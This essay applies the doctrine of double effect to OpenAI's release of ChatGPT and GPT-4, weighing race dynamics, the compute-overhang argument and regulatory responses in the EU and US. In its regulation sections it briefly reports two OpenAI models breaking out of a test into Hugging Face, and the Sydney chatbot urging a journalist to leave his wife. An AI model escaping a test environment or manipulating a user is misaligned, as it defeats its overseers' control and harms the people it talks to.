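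However, theologians applied double effect not only to killing but also to scandal, their term for leading others into wrongdoing. Mangan found that by the early seventeenth century they commonly applied it to cases where someone does something harmless while foreseeing that others will sin because of it. Suppose a doctor drinks a glass of wine at a village feast, knowing that a neighbour who drinks too much will follow his example. OpenAI's release was more like the doctor's drinking than like a bombing, at least if the harm is that rivals lower their standards. The comparison works less well if the harm is the earlier arrival of AGI, which could happen without anyone else behaving badly.

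The uncertainty of the harm is not a serious problem for this argument. In *Aquinas's Account of Double Effect*, Cavanaugh argues that Aquinas had in mind a defender who *risks* his attacker's life, whereas modern writers discuss harms that are bound to happen. If he is right, OpenAI's case is closer to Aquinas's than the tactical bomber's is. Hull, in *Deconstructing the doctrine of double effect* (2000), proposed that we can credibly claim to foresee a harm without intending it only when we are not certain that it will happen. Although he wanted to give up the doctrine altogether, OpenAI would do better on his test than the tactical bomber, because it could not have been certain that GPT-4 would lead to unsafe AGI.

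In Mangan's translation, the Salamanca theologians required a stronger reason for acting when the evil is greater, when the act is closer to the evil, when the evil is more certain to follow, and when there are fewer ways of preventing it afterwards. Unsafe AGI would be a very great evil, but GPT-4 was only a distant and uncertain cause of it. On the other hand, although OpenAI could withdraw its own product, it could not stop its competitors.

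The risk of early mistakes, which OpenAI took, does fall outside the doctrine. McIntyre discusses a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. He deliberately exposes her to a risk because he hopes to save her by replacing a large risk with a smaller one. Since the risk is his means, double effect cannot explain why he may operate. OpenAI's plan to prepare people for powerful AI by letting them make mistakes with weak AI is similar, except that a surgeon normally asks the patient first. The company needs some other justification for that risk. Acceleration does not seem to be a means, because people could have learned just as much from ChatGPT if no competitor had responded to it.

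The lack of identifiable victims weakens the doctrine in another way. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, thought involving people in a plan that harms them is especially hard to justify, because it treats them as available for one's own purposes. The terror bomber treats the civilians he kills as available in this way. OpenAI had no obvious use for the people who might one day suffer from a competitor's careless system.

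There is also no absolute ban on speeding up competition, and Murphy thinks it is unclear whether the doctrine would serve any purpose without absolute bans. McIntyre mentions a milder, secular version, in which a person may sometimes cause a harm as a means but needs a stronger justification than for causing it as a side effect. This version can apply to OpenAI, but it makes less difference, because enough benefit might justify acceleration even if OpenAI had intended it.

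### Does the doctrine add anything?

Some philosophers doubt that double effect explains even the cases about killing. Nancy Davis criticized it in 1984, as did McIntyre in "Doing Away with Double Effect" (2001). According to McIntyre's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these critics object that the proportionality condition requires only that the good be great enough to outweigh the harm, which is too vague to settle much. To reach a verdict, we have to find a principle that explains why a person may cause this kind of harm in this kind of case, and that principle, rather than double effect, then provides all the justification.

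In the morphine case, it matters that the patient is dying, is in severe pain and agrees to the treatment. Her consent isn't something one weighs against a harm. The customary rules of war require the tactical bomber to take constant care to spare civilians and to warn them when circumstances permit, but McIntyre points out that philosophers who discuss the example never mention a duty to warn. She suggests that the cases may have little in common except that each is an exception to the general prohibition on killing.

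The charge is quite persuasive in OpenAI's case, because we can ask whether it should have released GPT-4 in March 2023 without using the doctrine of double effect. We need to know how much society learned from the release, how much time was lost to the competition, and whether it would have been better to wait until September.

Defenders reply that intentions matter because they guide what people do. Delaney finds much of Cavanaugh's book unconvincing but agrees on this point. He imagines a pilot who not only enjoys civilian deaths but intends them. If the civilians survive the first blast, this pilot will probably turn round and try to hit them again.

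Moschella follows the Catholic philosophers Joseph Boyle, John Finnis and Germain Grisez. Much like Anscombe, she argues that absolute rules can only cover what we intend. Her reason is that every choice neglects something. Even when she stays at home to work on a paper, she may hurt the friends whose dinner invitation she declined. She also denies that proportionality is a simple sum. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five strangers towards one, but comparing the numbers is no longer enough if the one is your eight-year-old daughter.

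These replies are more convincing about intention than about proportionality. Cavanaugh's own version requires a person to consider all her relevant obligations when she weighs the good against the harm. This makes the condition less vague, but Cavanaugh thereby concedes much of what Davis and McIntyre say, since those obligations will then decide most cases, probably including OpenAI's. Still, OpenAI's intention makes some difference. If rivals ignored its launch, a company that wanted a race would be disappointed and would publicize its next launch more, while a company that merely put up with a race would be relieved and would have good reason to keep its next launch quiet.

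## Whether faster development was a side effect or a means

OpenAI's defence depends on the claim that acceleration was neither its goal nor a means to its goal. There is no sign that the company wanted a race for its own sake. But in early 2023 it published a reason for thinking that AGI would be safer if it came soon, and anyone who hastens AGI for that reason is using acceleration as a means to safety. The claim is true if OpenAI released its systems only to prepare the public, but at least partly false if it also released them to bring AGI forward.

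### The "safest quadrant"

In a note to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI distinguished the timeline (how long it takes to build AGI) from takeoff (how fast AI improves after that). The timeline can be short or long and takeoff slow or fast, which gives four possible futures. OpenAI wrote that "many of us" thought the "safest quadrant" was a short timeline with a slow takeoff.

A slow takeoff would be safer. If AI takes ten years rather than a month to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, researchers can study each system before they build the next, and governments can pass laws in between. OpenAI also preferred a short timeline, even though a long one would seem to give everybody more time. It thought that developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon, presumably because only a few companies would be able to build it. It also thought that a short timeline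 made a slow takeoff more likely, because there would be less of a "compute overhang".

A compute overhang is unused computing power that would let AI improve suddenly once somebody found the right methods. The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI system's ability depends on its developers' methods and on how much computing power they have.
2. Chips get better and more plentiful every year, even if nobody is trying to build AGI.
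3. If developers find the right methods early, they will need nearly all the computing power they can get, and further progress will have to wait for more chips.
4. If they find the methods late, much more computing power than they need will already exist, and they can use it at once.
5. AGI that arrives early will therefore probably improve more slowly afterwards.

Suppose running one AGI takes 100 units of computing power, and the richest developer can afford 100 units in 2030 and twice as much every two years after that. If it learns how to build AGI in 2030, it can run only one and must wait until 2032 to run a second. If it learns how in 2040, it can afford 3,200 units, so it can immediately set 32 AGIs to work on improving themselves.

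On this view, a short timeline is good only as a way to get a slower takeoff. A long timeline followed by a slow takeoff would be better, because people would have more time before AGI and just as much after it. OpenAI claims that this combination is unlikely and that people therefore have to give up some time now to get more later. That could be a good trade, because researchers would spend the later years studying systems much more like the dangerous ones.

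The argument is weaker if developers are not yet using most of the computing power they could afford. In 2023 they could still have spent far more on chips, so a method discovered then would also have allowed a jump in capabilities. A popular product also gives investors a reason to pay for more chips, and Altman later tried to expand the supply, so ChatGPT may have added to spare computing power as well as using it up.

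### Did OpenAI act on the argument?

If OpenAI released a system partly to shorten the timeline to AGI, and so to slow the takeoff, then AGI's earlier arrival was a means to the safety OpenAI wanted. This part of the plan would fail if the timeline stayed the same, just as a terror bomber's raid would fail if the residents were away. Under the doctrine of double effect, such a means cannot count as a side effect.

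OpenAI could reply that the doctrine of double effect only forbids using a *bad* effect as a means, and that it thought an early AGI would be good. But anyone who makes the compute argument admits that people lose years of preparation in exchange for a slower takeoff, and the protective intention was supposed to give them time to prepare.

Even if OpenAI wanted AGI sooner, a decline in safety standards could still be a side effect. The plan would work better if rivals hurried but stayed careful. Careless rivals would make it harder to coordinate, and easier coordination was OpenAI's other reason for preferring a short timeline.

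The note, which OpenAI published three months after ChatGPT, describes only a belief that short timelines are safer, which OpenAI could hold without doing anything to shorten them. Altman went further in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he called a slow takeoff with short timelines "the most likely good world" and said OpenAI tried to have the most impact in that world and "to try to push for that kind of a world". OpenAI could try to have an impact in that world just because it expected AGI soon and wanted to be useful when it came, but pushing for that world means trying to bring it about.

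The GPT-4 system card suggests instead that faster development was a side effect. Less than three weeks after publishing the note, OpenAI listed faster timelines among the risks of releasing the model, and it had asked forecasters how to reduce the effect. A company trying to bring AGI forward would probably not have done that.

Perhaps different people wrote the two documents, and "many of us" allows for colleagues who disagreed. Or perhaps OpenAI thought a short timeline was safe if it came from steady research but not if it came from a race, because racing companies don't coordinate. That would be a sensible position, but it wouldn't help defend the release of ChatGPT, because if ChatGPT shortened the timeline, it did so mainly by starting a race. Most likely, bringing AGI forward was not the company's settled purpose when it released GPT-4, although Altman and some of his colleagues saw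 advantages in a shorter timeline.

### Three arguments for speed

The American blogger Scott Alexander (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that the public case for a gradual transition supported releasing one system, waiting until people had adapted to it, and then releasing another, but not moving as fast as OpenAI was. He had not asked OpenAI for its reasons, but he guessed at three further arguments for "burning timeline", or using up the years left before AI becomes dangerous.

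The race argument starts from the assumption that careful developers are, say, two years ahead of careless ones, so they can slow down for two years at some point without losing the lead. If they slow down now, safety researchers will get two extra years to study chatbots. If they slow down just before AI becomes dangerous, researchers will get two extra years to study systems that might invent weapons, which would be more useful. The careful developers should therefore continue at full speed for now.

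Alexander's compute argument resembles the one in OpenAI's note. He supposed that people could probably handle an AI with an IQ of 200 but perhaps not one with an IQ of 1000. If researchers have already found the best methods, getting from one to the other will take much bigger computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. If they have missed easy improvements, the weaker AI might find them itself and reach an IQ of 1000 before anyone notices.

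The fire alarm argument is that an AI will eventually do something frightening, such as killing a few people with a drone, and that governments will then take the danger seriously. It would be better for this to happen five years before the most dangerous systems arrive than five months before, and developing AI faster now might lengthen that warning time.

Acceleration plays a different role in each argument. Someone who accepts the race argument wants rivals to stay behind, so speeding them up is a side effect that undermines the plan. Someone who accepts the compute argument wants the technology to advance sooner, no matter who develops it. The fire alarm argument is the strangest because it depends on an accident that its supporters presumably don't want.

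Alexander was sceptical of all three. DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, once thought it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI caught up. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and small startups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E. This evidence nearly refutes the race argument, especially since ChatGPT later provoked one of OpenAI's richest competitors. It weakens the compute argument much less, because that argument doesn't require anyone to stay ahead.

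His other objections apply more widely. Safety researchers told him that they already had enough work to do on existing systems. One thought that acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did. If so, a year of research on today's systems is nearly as useful as a year on tomorrow's, and there is less to gain by trading one for the other. The arguments for acceleration also depend on companies becoming cautious just when their products are most lucrative, after years of hurrying.

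Events since then have tested only part of this. In spring 2026 Altman said that "it does feel like we are somehow in the takeoff", according to a transcript on CEO Interviews. In September, OpenAI said that AI agents were speeding up its research but that people still set the priorities and decided whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" systems (Fortune, 2026). More than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully in four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. This looks like a fairly gradual takeoff so far, but OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition started slowly. Even a takeoff that stayed slow would not prove that hurrying had made it slow.

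### The publicity that taught people and alerted rivals

OpenAI's main case for early release has nothing to do with spare computing power. It is that people will not prepare for something they haven't noticed. Altman told the venture capital firm a16z in late 2025 that before ChatGPT people had dismissed AGI or said they didn't care, and then "all of a sudden they really cared". On this rationale the release had two effects with a common cause:

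- Release → public attention → people and governments learn about AI → they prepare for it.
- Release → public attention → rivals hurry → AGI arrives sooner, possibly from less careful developers.

On the compute argument there is only one chain, and acceleration is in the middle of it:

- Release → developers and investors hurry → AGI arrives sooner → less unused computing power → slower takeoff → more time to prepare.

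Even if Google had not reacted to ChatGPT, the public would still have learned what a chatbot could do. Publicity was therefore OpenAI's means of informing the public, and the rivals' reaction was a side effect. Altman probably wanted a good deal of publicity, but that does not mean he wanted competitors to panic. He told Fridman that he had argued for releasing ChatGPT because he thought it would do very well, though he had expected it to be perhaps the tenth-fastest-growing product in history, not the fastest.

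One might object that OpenAI could not tell the public about its chatbot without telling Google, and that the two effects were perhaps so close that anyone who intended one intended the other. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes the classic example, from the English philosopher Philippa Foot. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, the water is rising behind him, and the explorers trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. If they used it, they could hardly claim that they only wanted to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect. Foot agreed that this would be ridiculous but found it hard to say how close two effects must be before intending one counts as intending the other.

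The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made the difficulty worse by pointing out that the terror bomber doesn't strictly need the civilians to die, only to seem dead until the war is over. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994), McMahan warns that if people intend only what is strictly necessary for their purposes, the doctrine will permit almost anything.

Closeness only weakly connects publicity with acceleration. Google was bound to hear about a famous chatbot, but the harm came only from its managers' decision to reassign staff and hurry out a product, and they could have decided otherwise. The connection seems closer in the compute argument, because the way to use up spare computing power is to build better AI sooner. If OpenAI said that it only wanted to use up that power and that the early arrival of AGI was incidental, it would sound rather like the explorers with their dynamite.

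Critics can make mistakes here too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. We may be tempted to say that he meant to kill the workman, though we would not say so if he had done it to save five people. Yet in both cases the workman's death plays no part in saving the flower or the people. Similarly, someone who thinks ChatGPT was a disaster may feel certain that OpenAI intended the race when their only reason is that the race was bad.

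### Quinn and Kamm on using people

Quinn tried to avoid the problem of closeness by asking whether a plan uses the people it harms. He called agency "direct" if people are harmed at least partly because the agent deliberately involved them in something that served his purpose. The terror bomber is a direct agent because he means his bombs to hit the residents, whether he needs them dead or only apparently dead. The tactical bomber has no use for the residents, so his agency is indirect. Quinn thought direct agency was sometimes permissible, but that it needs a greater benefit to justify it than indirect agency does.

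On the compute argument, OpenAI's agency looks direct. It would be bringing the transition forward for everyone in order to make it slower, and anyone who suffered because they were unprepared would be suffering from a change OpenAI had chosen for them.

Under the publicity rationale, OpenAI had no use for the future victims of a careless rival, but it did want people to try ChatGPT, and the number who did helped to alarm Google. If a competitor's system one day harms one of those early users, she will have contributed a little to the harm by trying ChatGPT. It would be strange to call OpenAI a direct agent of that harm on these grounds, but Quinn's definition implies it, and Fischer and colleagues show that the definition has other implications like this. In one example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library, so he gets Sam to leave by making up a story about music at a coffeehouse,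 and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. Sam died because Jack involved him in his plan, but nobody would compare Jack to a terror bomber.

Quinn limited his principle to acts that would violate somebody's rights whatever the agent intended. This limit doesn't help with Jack, who had no right to lie to Sam, but it does help OpenAI, because people who freely tried a chatbot couldn't complain that their rights had been violated. McMahan thinks the limit excuses too many people. Suppose a man asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and close the car windows, and lightning kills the uncle. If the man ignored a one-in-a-million risk, we would call the death bad luck. If he hoped lightning would kill his uncle so that he could inherit, we would judge him more harshly, even though the request violated no right in either case.

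McMahan's example suggests that what OpenAI hoped for matters, however small the risk. A company that released a chatbot knowing it might start a race would be like the first nephew, except that the risk was far larger. A company that hoped to bring AGI forward would be relying on the danger, like the second nephew, but in order to benefit the people it endangered.

The American philosopher Frances Kamm offers a more favourable description of that hope. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) explains it with her example of a party. We want to give a party for fun, but it will make a mess, and we wouldn't give it if we had to clean up alone. We expect our friends to feel indebted and help, so we go ahead. We give the party *because* they will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted. Kamm calls her doctrine "triple effect" because it adds such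 effects, which we rely on without aiming at them, to the intended and merely foreseen effects of the older doctrine of double effect.

OpenAI might have reasoned in the same way. On this account, it wanted to release GPT-4 so that people could learn from it, but it worried that the release would bring AGI closer. It then concluded from the compute argument that an earlier AGI might not be so bad, because takeoff would be slower. It went ahead because of that advantage, but it did not release anything in order to shorten the timeline. This explanation fits the note's cautious wording well, but not Altman's remark about pushing for such a world.

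Liao doubts that Kamm's distinction matters morally, and the fire alarm argument gives him some support. Someone who speeds up AI because a small disaster would alert governments to the danger may not be aiming at the disaster, but the victims' families would not see that as much of an excuse. The distinction is more useful for predicting what a company will do next. If OpenAI used the compute argument only to ease a worry, it should have slowed down when the argument began to look weak, whereas if it wanted a short timeline, it would have looked for other ways to get one.

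### The surgeon's defence and the missing consent

Even if OpenAI used an earlier AGI as a means, it may not have acted wrongly. In *Failures of Just War Theory*, Kamm criticizes the doctrine's prohibition on intending harm and discusses cases in which even terror bombing would be permissible. A less extreme example is surgery, in which a doctor imposes a smaller risk to avert a greater one. If the compute argument is right, OpenAI did something similar by exposing people to an early, gradual AGI to spare them a late, sudden one.

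A surgeon usually knows roughly how many patients survive with and without the operation. Nobody had such figures for AI takeoffs, which weakens the otherwise attractive comparison. OpenAI had an interesting theory but no previous cases to test it against.

The surgeon's patient also stands to gain from the risk he runs, but not everyone endangered by an earlier AGI does. A woman who was eighty-five in 2023 might live to see AGI if it came early but not if it came late. Bringing it forward would expose her to a new danger without sparing her the later one, which she wouldn't have lived to face, though she might also enjoy some of the benefits. Her position is a little like that of a soldier whose comrade pushes him onto a grenade to protect the others. We admire a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, but the philosopher Shelly Kagan points out, in a passage cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia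 of Philosophy, that we would certainly say someone who pushed him onto it intended the harm.

The patient has also agreed to the operation. Consent isn't always necessary. A parent may throw a child from the window of a burning building without asking her, because there is no time for discussion, the child can't judge the danger, and the parent is responsible for her. OpenAI had no such authority over the public, and it had time to ask. OpenAI itself wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that there should be "public consultation for major decisions" about AGI, and it is hard to think of a more major one than whether to have AGI sooner.

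OpenAI could not have asked everyone. If every person could veto a change in the timeline, nobody could slow AI down either, since OpenAI believes delay is dangerous too. A more reasonable requirement would be to give governments, which can at least roughly speak for the public, a chance to object beforehand. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its reasoning, but it did so after releasing ChatGPT.

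Consent matters much more if OpenAI was trying to bring AGI forward for everyone's good than if acceleration was only a side effect, because people cannot ask permission for every effect their actions may have on strangers. A surgeon who operates without consent should be very sure that the patient would otherwise die, and a view about takeoff speeds that "many of us" held falls far short of that certainty.

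## Whether early release gave society and regulators enough in return

Even if OpenAI never wanted a race, the doctrine of double effect permits a release only if it does enough good to justify the race it may cause. OpenAI argued that using early systems would give people time and experience to prepare for more powerful ones. ChatGPT gave them experience but probably left them less time, so they had to make better use of the remaining years. Given what OpenAI could have known in 2022, the expected benefits of releasing ChatGPT probably justified the risk of a race. The case for releasing GPT-4 is more doubtful, and governments have since done less with the experience than OpenAI might have hoped.

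### How to weigh the good against the harm

Critics of double effect find its proportionality condition too vague to settle much, but Catholic moral textbooks asked for more than a comparison of sizes. Cataldo reports five standards that they generally used to decide how strong a reason someone needs before she may tolerate a bad effect. She needs a stronger reason:

- the worse the effect is;
- the more it depends on her act;
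- the more closely it follows from her act;
- the more certain it is to happen;
- the greater her duty to prevent it.

The Salamanca theologians had a similar list. By its standards, unsafe AGI was a very great evil but a distant and uncertain effect. It is less clear how much the race depended on OpenAI, or what duty the company had to prevent it.

OpenAI's rivals were only months behind, so somebody else would probably have released a popular chatbot before long. That would lessen OpenAI's blame for the race, because its release may have affected when the race began more than whether it happened.

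An ordinary software firm has no special duty to keep its competitors careful, but OpenAI volunteered for one, and that counts against it. Its Charter, which Alexander quotes, promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. By promising to leave a race near the end, OpenAI accepted some responsibility for not starting one.

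Whether a release was permissible also depends on what OpenAI could reasonably expect when it went ahead. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the decision was right, just as a freak frost in May doesn't show that a farmer was foolish to sow in April after weeks of mild weather. Later events are still useful evidence, because they can show that an expectation was naive from the start. OpenAI has also kept releasing systems, and should have learned from the results.

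When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it expected a small demonstration to attract modest interest. That helps to excuse it for not foreseeing a large harm, but it also means that OpenAI can't take credit for aiming at a large benefit. The main benefit it could expect was feedback from users, which probably justified what then looked like a small risk. By March 2023, OpenAI could expect the release of GPT-4 to do more good and also more harm, because it had seen ChatGPT draw worldwide attention to AI and had a forecast that delaying GPT-4 would reduce acceleration.

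### Twenty years or eight

Alexander gives figures that show how large the benefit of early release might have to be. In 2022, forecasts on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, put the arrival of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, at about 2043. By early 2023 they put it at 2031. The expected time to prepare had fallen from twenty years to eight. To get as much useful work done in eight years as they would have in twenty, people would have to do 2.5 times as much each year.

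Blaming OpenAI for all twelve lost years would be unfair. Other companies were making progress too, and Alexander thought the new forecast had moved somewhat too far. The table shows how the break-even point changes if OpenAI's releases caused only part of the shift.

| Share of the shift due to OpenAI | Years lost | Years left | Work needed per year, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 8 | 2.5 times |
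| Half | 6 | 14 | 1.43 times |
| A quarter | 3 | 17 | 1.18 times |
| A tenth | 1.2 | 18.8 | 1.06 times |

People can also start to expect an event sooner without the event itself moving closer. A doctor who tells a patient about a tumour doesn't shorten her life, though she will now expect to die sooner. Some of the people who moved their predictions to 2031 may have learned from ChatGPT how far AI had already come. If superintelligence was always going to arrive around then, the release didn't take any time away from them, and it stopped people from planning as if they had twenty years.

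This is probably the best argument for early release. The shorter forecast no longer looks so excessive, which helps OpenAI's case. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that the best systems seemed more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%. But the race after ChatGPT may have helped make the forecast come true, and we can't tell how much from the date alone.

Some kinds of work are easier to increase 2.5 times than others. A government with four people working on AI would need to hire six more. But a parliament can't debate 2.5 times as fast, and the safety researchers Alexander spoke to were already fully occupied. Early release could therefore help most where hardly anyone had been preparing, which in 2022 meant most governments and nearly all of the public.

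The calculation leaves out lower safety standards, the other part of acceleration. It also assumes every year is equally useful, which people who worry about a compute overhang would dispute.

### What Europe did with the lesson

The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from the European Union. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act used an AI system's intended purpose to decide whether it was high-risk, as *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) explains. A program that sorts job applications would face stricter rules than one that recommends films. ChatGPT fitted badly into this scheme because people can use it for almost anything.

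ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) credits ChatGPT with significant changes to the Act, above all a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI.

That may give early release slightly too much credit. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted its own version of the Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* records that this text already had a new title on AI systems with many possible uses, and WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) reports that it resulted from months of negotiation. Governments had therefore noticed the problem before ChatGPT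 came out, though they had not yet written special rules for the most powerful models.

The final Act has such rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. GPT-4 and similar models qualify, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the developers of the most advanced models must take measures against several risks, including the loss of human control. OpenAI said early release would make this kind of law possible.

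The competition after ChatGPT also gave governments a reason not to regulate. France, Germany and Italy opposed rules for the models underlying chatbots, essentially to protect two European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation*. France resisted any binding duties on such developers, but EU member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the AI Act's text in February 2024, as Euronews' *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act* (2024) reported. By then Mistral had released Mixtral 8x7B, which outperformed the model behind the original ChatGPT but fell below the act's threshold for systemic risk.

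The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models only on 2 August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's launch. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents, examine models, order changes, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

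These are serious powers, but the AI Office has few people to use them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai).

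By Alexander's figures, about three and a half of Europe's eight years passed before it could enforce these rules. Drafting the law in that time was a form of preparation. But if the EU got no more done in those years than it would have without ChatGPT, it would have to do nearly 3.7 times as much in each remaining year to end up equally prepared.

The EU has also postponed other parts of the AI Act. Rules for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and policing, were due to apply in August 2026. Six days before that deadline, an amendment called the AI Omnibus moved most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that many of the technical standards companies need were still unfinished. Officials and engineers may need years to agree on how to test a model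 that a developer can release within months.

The Omnibus weakened one duty that bears directly on OpenAI's argument. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they need only take steps to support that understanding. But the Omnibus also strengthened regulation by giving the AI Office more power and banning apps that make fake nude images of real people. According to Gao, only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 whom to contact about enforcing the Act, though the deadline was August 2025.

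*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act tacitly assumes that developers can set clear bounds on an AI system when they release it and that its risks will stay fairly stable. These assumptions suit a chatbot better than an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. European legislators did learn from ChatGPT, but by the time they could enforce what they had learned, they were dealing with agents.

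### What remains of the American response

The United States responded faster, but its response was easier to undo. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the developers of the most powerful models. In July, OpenAI, Google and five other companies promised the White House they would test their systems for dangers before releasing them. In October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

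All this probably would not have happened in 2023 without ChatGPT. But Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The companies' promises were voluntary, and by December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on the most powerful models.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, saw little prospect of Congress acting on AI in 2025. In an interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, she attributed this largely to doubts in Congress that AI would become as powerful as some of its developers expected. She also thought Congress was badly broken for reasons unrelated to AI. Legislators might act after a crisis, but she expected them to overreact. If she is right about their doubts, more than two years of using chatbots had not convinced them that AI would become that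 powerful, which is what OpenAI most needed them to learn.

It would be harsh to blame OpenAI for the decision of a president whose 2024 election win it couldn't have foreseen. But the company could have known in March 2023 that an executive order lasts only as long as presidents want it to, and that Congress seldom passes major laws on technology. Alexander warned at about that time that plans to give up time now for more safety later depend on governments responding responsibly to a crisis. A sensible forecaster would have expected American rules to arrive quickly only if they were weak or easy to reverse.

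### What people learned from using AI

ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people, with more than 800 million using it every week by December 2025, according to *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried* (Fore, 2025). But regular use doesn't necessarily prepare people for later advances. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, and it called the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it "immense". After three years, iterative deployment seems to have taught the public less about what AI could do in 2025 than about the AI available in 2022.

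People may also learn the wrong thing from early release. The podcast interview with Toner describes how Sydney, the new Bing's chatbot, tried to persuade the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. This alarmed the public, but people who worked on AI were less alarmed, because Roose had steered the conversation in that direction and nothing dangerous had happened. Nobody can choose which incident will get the public's attention, so early release is a rather unreliable way to teach people about AI.

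United Nations University's *The Great AI Release* says that schools, legislators and systems for detecting fakes were all unprepared for ChatGPT, and calls its release one of the largest uncontrolled social experiments in history. OpenAI could answer that all three would have been just as unprepared five years later, because people rarely prepare for things they have never seen. The criticism is strong only if somebody would have used the extra time, and before ChatGPT few schools had much reason to teach pupils about chatbots.

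Altman himself told the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon in December 2025 that he was worried about the "rate of change" in the world, and that no other technology had spread so fast. He added that one could imagine OpenAI failing to introduce AI in a way that gave people time to adapt. These were talk-show remarks rather than a considered verdict on the policy, but giving people time to adapt was the main point of iterative deployment, and AI spread so fast partly because OpenAI had made it available to everyone.

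OpenAI also expects less from regulation than it once did. In 2023 it hoped that a gradual transition would give governments time to regulate. In November 2025 it described two possible futures. If AI develops like earlier technologies, people will have a chance to adapt and ordinary policy should work. If superintelligence arrives faster than society can normally adapt, OpenAI does not expect "typical regulation" to do much. It suggested that developers would then need to work closely with several governments. That may be wise, but if OpenAI is right about regulation, rules written for chatbots would do little in the future it fears most.

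It is harder to say what developers learned about safety, because nobody seems to have measured it. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This supports building such models more than releasing them, since a company can study how a model works without letting the public use it. A release mainly teaches developers about users, such as what they ask for, how they get around safeguards and when they believe a false answer. That knowledge helps developers prevent misuse, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a far more capable system would follow instructions.

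In the same post OpenAI said it was important for safety to progress faster relative to capability. This is a stricter test than Alexander's, because a release could make safety research 2.5 times as productive and still fail it by speeding up capability research even more. ChatGPT drew talent and money to both kinds of research. Capability research probably gained more, because much of the money came from companies that wanted to sell a chatbot.

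### Whether weak systems prepare anyone for strong ones

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, read a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond* at Altman's invitation. He doubted that releasing weak systems would smooth out the sharp changes he expected later or do much to help governments and the public adapt. He thought people would still get only one chance at the hardest problems. The policy looked to him like a rationalization for continuing enjoyable work on more capable AI. He wrote that if capabilities stopped advancing, safety researchers would have many years of work to do on existing systems, including finding out how they work inside.

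Soares is probably right that releases can't do much to slow a later jump directly. If an AI system can improve itself enormously in a few weeks, it will do so whether or not the public spent years with its predecessors. But OpenAI mainly claimed that releases prepare people, and people who have adapted to several small changes may cope better with a big one. Soares could reply that this preparation would be no use against a jump as large as the one he expects. Progress has been fairly gradual since 2023, but this is only weak evidence against him, because he expects the jump to come later.

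In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner gave a more hopeful account of how society might adapt. She notes that a new AI capability is very expensive at first but quickly becomes cheap. OpenAI estimates that the cost of a given level of intelligence has fallen about fortyfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 this year will cost $25 next year and about 63 cents the year after. If a new model can help a novice make a biological weapon, governments may keep it from terrorists for a while, but probably not forever.

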